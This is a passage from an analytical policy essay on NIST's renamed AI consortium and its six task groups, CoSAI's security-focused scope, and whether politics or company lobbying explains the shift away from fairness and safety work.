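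The change did more for innovation and adoption. NIST says the consortium will promote the use of American AI technology and invest in AI-enabled science. That benefits every company that sells AI, whether it trains, hosts or protects models.

Neither version contained a behavioural safety commitment. In 2023 NIST wanted guidance and benchmarks for capabilities that could cause harm, but it didn't propose that developers withhold models with bad results. The research subjects that disappeared in 2026 might have helped somebody write such a rule later.

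### Six task groups

The new task groups cover more of models' behaviour than the consortium's name and aims would suggest.

| Task group | Work | Concern with behaviour or misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and evaluation "zero drafts" | Write early drafts of standards on whether a system meets its design requirements | Only if the requirements cover behaviour |
| Annotation for AI Risks and Validity | Build tools to assess AI's risks and impacts | Probably |
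| Evaluation and Measurement Methods | Find gaps and open questions in the science of evaluation | Indirectly |
| Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL) | Study misinformation, leaks, flawed reasoning and susceptibility to attack | Yes, including bias by name |
| Documentation Cards | Write templates for describing data, models, systems and tests | Only through what developers disclose |
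| Chemical and Biological Security | Share methods for measuring and evaluating AI in these fields | Yes |

The word "bias" therefore remains in the title of one group, BENGAL, which works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, and aims to make language models useful for intelligence analysis. Analysts need a model that doesn't invent facts, but the group is unlikely to study whether a model treats job applicants fairly.

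NIST is restarting the chemical and biological group from the earlier consortium. The group's subject is close to that of the weapons threshold in Anthropic's scaling policy and the novice tests that the Frontier Model Forum describes. Better methods could make such thresholds harder to dispute, along with the choice of baseline, which the Forum left open.

None of the six groups works solely on protecting AI systems from attackers. Two of BENGAL's four problems, leaks and susceptibility to attack, concern security. The other two, misinformation and flawed reasoning, are close to subjects that CoSAI's charter excludes. The renamed consortium thus covers behaviour that CoSAI has excluded since 2024. If the government still works on these subjects, official pressure can't easily explain why CoSAI excludes them.

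The notice's wider list of 13 focus areas does include cybersecurity and high-security data centres, alongside healthcare, agriculture, post-deployment monitoring and others, according to PolicyRisk's summary, *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026).

The "zero drafts" give companies the clearest route to influence. NIST's group will write them with contributions from interested parties and then submit them to standards bodies led by the private sector. A company could help write a draft in the consortium and later vote on the finished standard in one of those bodies. Shrishak's point about whoever supplies the first text would then apply to a government body too.

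### What companies asked for

Companies' comments on the AI Action Plan, filed in 2025 before the plan appeared in July, would be the best evidence of whether they wanted the government to change direction. FedScoop traces the consortium's new name and scope to a recommendation in that plan. Four kinds of request would be worth comparing across developers and security vendors. The table's last column gives requests that companies made on other occasions.

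| Request | What it would suggest about members' interests | Example from another occasion |
|---|---|---|
| Security standards | Fits the argument from interest, especially if deployers carry the duties | NVIDIA's alliance wanted public money for shared security tools in July 2026 |
| Government evaluation of models | Counts slightly against it, since a test without consequences costs little | OpenAI wanted more money and support for the federal centre by August 2026 |
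| Binding limits | Counts strongly against it if the limits would affect the company's own models | Anthropic wanted the government to be able to halt models in November 2026 |
| Relief from state law | Fits it if the company offers no federal limit in exchange | OpenAI wanted federal rather than Californian rules in 2024 |

These examples can't replace the comments on the plan. Three of the four came after both the plan and the US institute's change of name, so they can't have caused either. By then, the summer's attacks had also changed what companies could safely say. A request that OpenAI made in early 2025, when it was under less pressure, would be better evidence of what it wanted. Companies' comments on NIST's guidance about securing AI could also show whether vendors and developers wanted duties on training and release as well as on deployment.

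OpenAI's request for the centre doesn't fit the idea that developers simply want as little government scrutiny as possible. The centre's budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's according to an Associated Press article carried by ABC News, or just over a sixth according to Transformer. A developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny could have let the centre stay small.

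A larger centre could still serve OpenAI's interests. Good test results from a respected federal body would reassure customers, and Congress might be more willing to override state laws if it trusted a national tester. OpenAI would risk little by asking for more tests, because the centre can't block a model's release. Asking Congress to give the centre that power would be stronger evidence that the company wasn't just pursuing its own interests.

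Some politicians shared OpenAI's view. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that a House committee unanimously approved a bill to write CAISI into law, with $20 million a year. The bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thought the centre needed closer to $100 million, and Trump's science adviser agreed that it could use more. Obernolte cited the attack on Hugging Face as a reason for urgency. Politicians therefore had their own reasons to favour more testing, and OpenAI's request doesn't show that the company persuaded them.

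### Politics or company influence

Politics explains the American changes well, without any need to invoke CoSAI's guidance. NIST cited an order by Biden as the basis for the first consortium and an order by Trump as part of the basis for the second. Republicans had already said in their 2024 platform that they would reject Biden's approach, and Lutnick made the same argument when he complained about censorship and regulation. In Britain, Kyle's stated reasons were also political, since crime and national security are ordinary concerns for a government.

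Company influence explains some other decisions better. The plan for a federal body on frontier standards stalled after Meta's and NVIDIA's chief executives opposed it, and Transformer reports that business leaders are among those competing to influence the decision on Anthropic's models. But these companies didn't all want the same thing, and the government treated them differently. The administration removed a director partly over his links to Anthropic and blocked two of that company's models, so it was plainly not serving frontier developers as a group.

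Governments and companies could have reinforced each other's focus on security. Once a government stops asking about fairness or wider social effects, a company has less reason to spend staff time on them, and a consortium that already leaves them out looks more normal. Officials who want practical guidance can then use what consortia have written, which is mostly about security. NIST and CoSAI have had a formal place to exchange plans since April 2026, when both helped found MOSAIC.

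The evidence for this is still mostly circumstantial. CoSAI may have renamed its governance workstream while governments were renaming their institutes, but the new name only restored its charter's wording. A federal guideline that took its scope or wording from CoSAI would be stronger evidence that CoSAI influenced government. To show that government influenced CoSAI, critics could look for a proposal on model behaviour that CoSAI's members dropped after a government renamed its institute, particularly if the minutes mentioned the change in official policy.

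Since May 2026, the changes at NIST have also made division of labour a weaker justification for CoSAI's narrow scope. In 2024 a founder could reasonably have said that a government consortium with many of the same members was already working on safety and fairness. That answer still holds for chemical and biological risk and for some errors of reasoning, but NIST no longer asks new members for expertise in fairness or AI safety, and CoSAI doesn't appear to have widened its charter in response.
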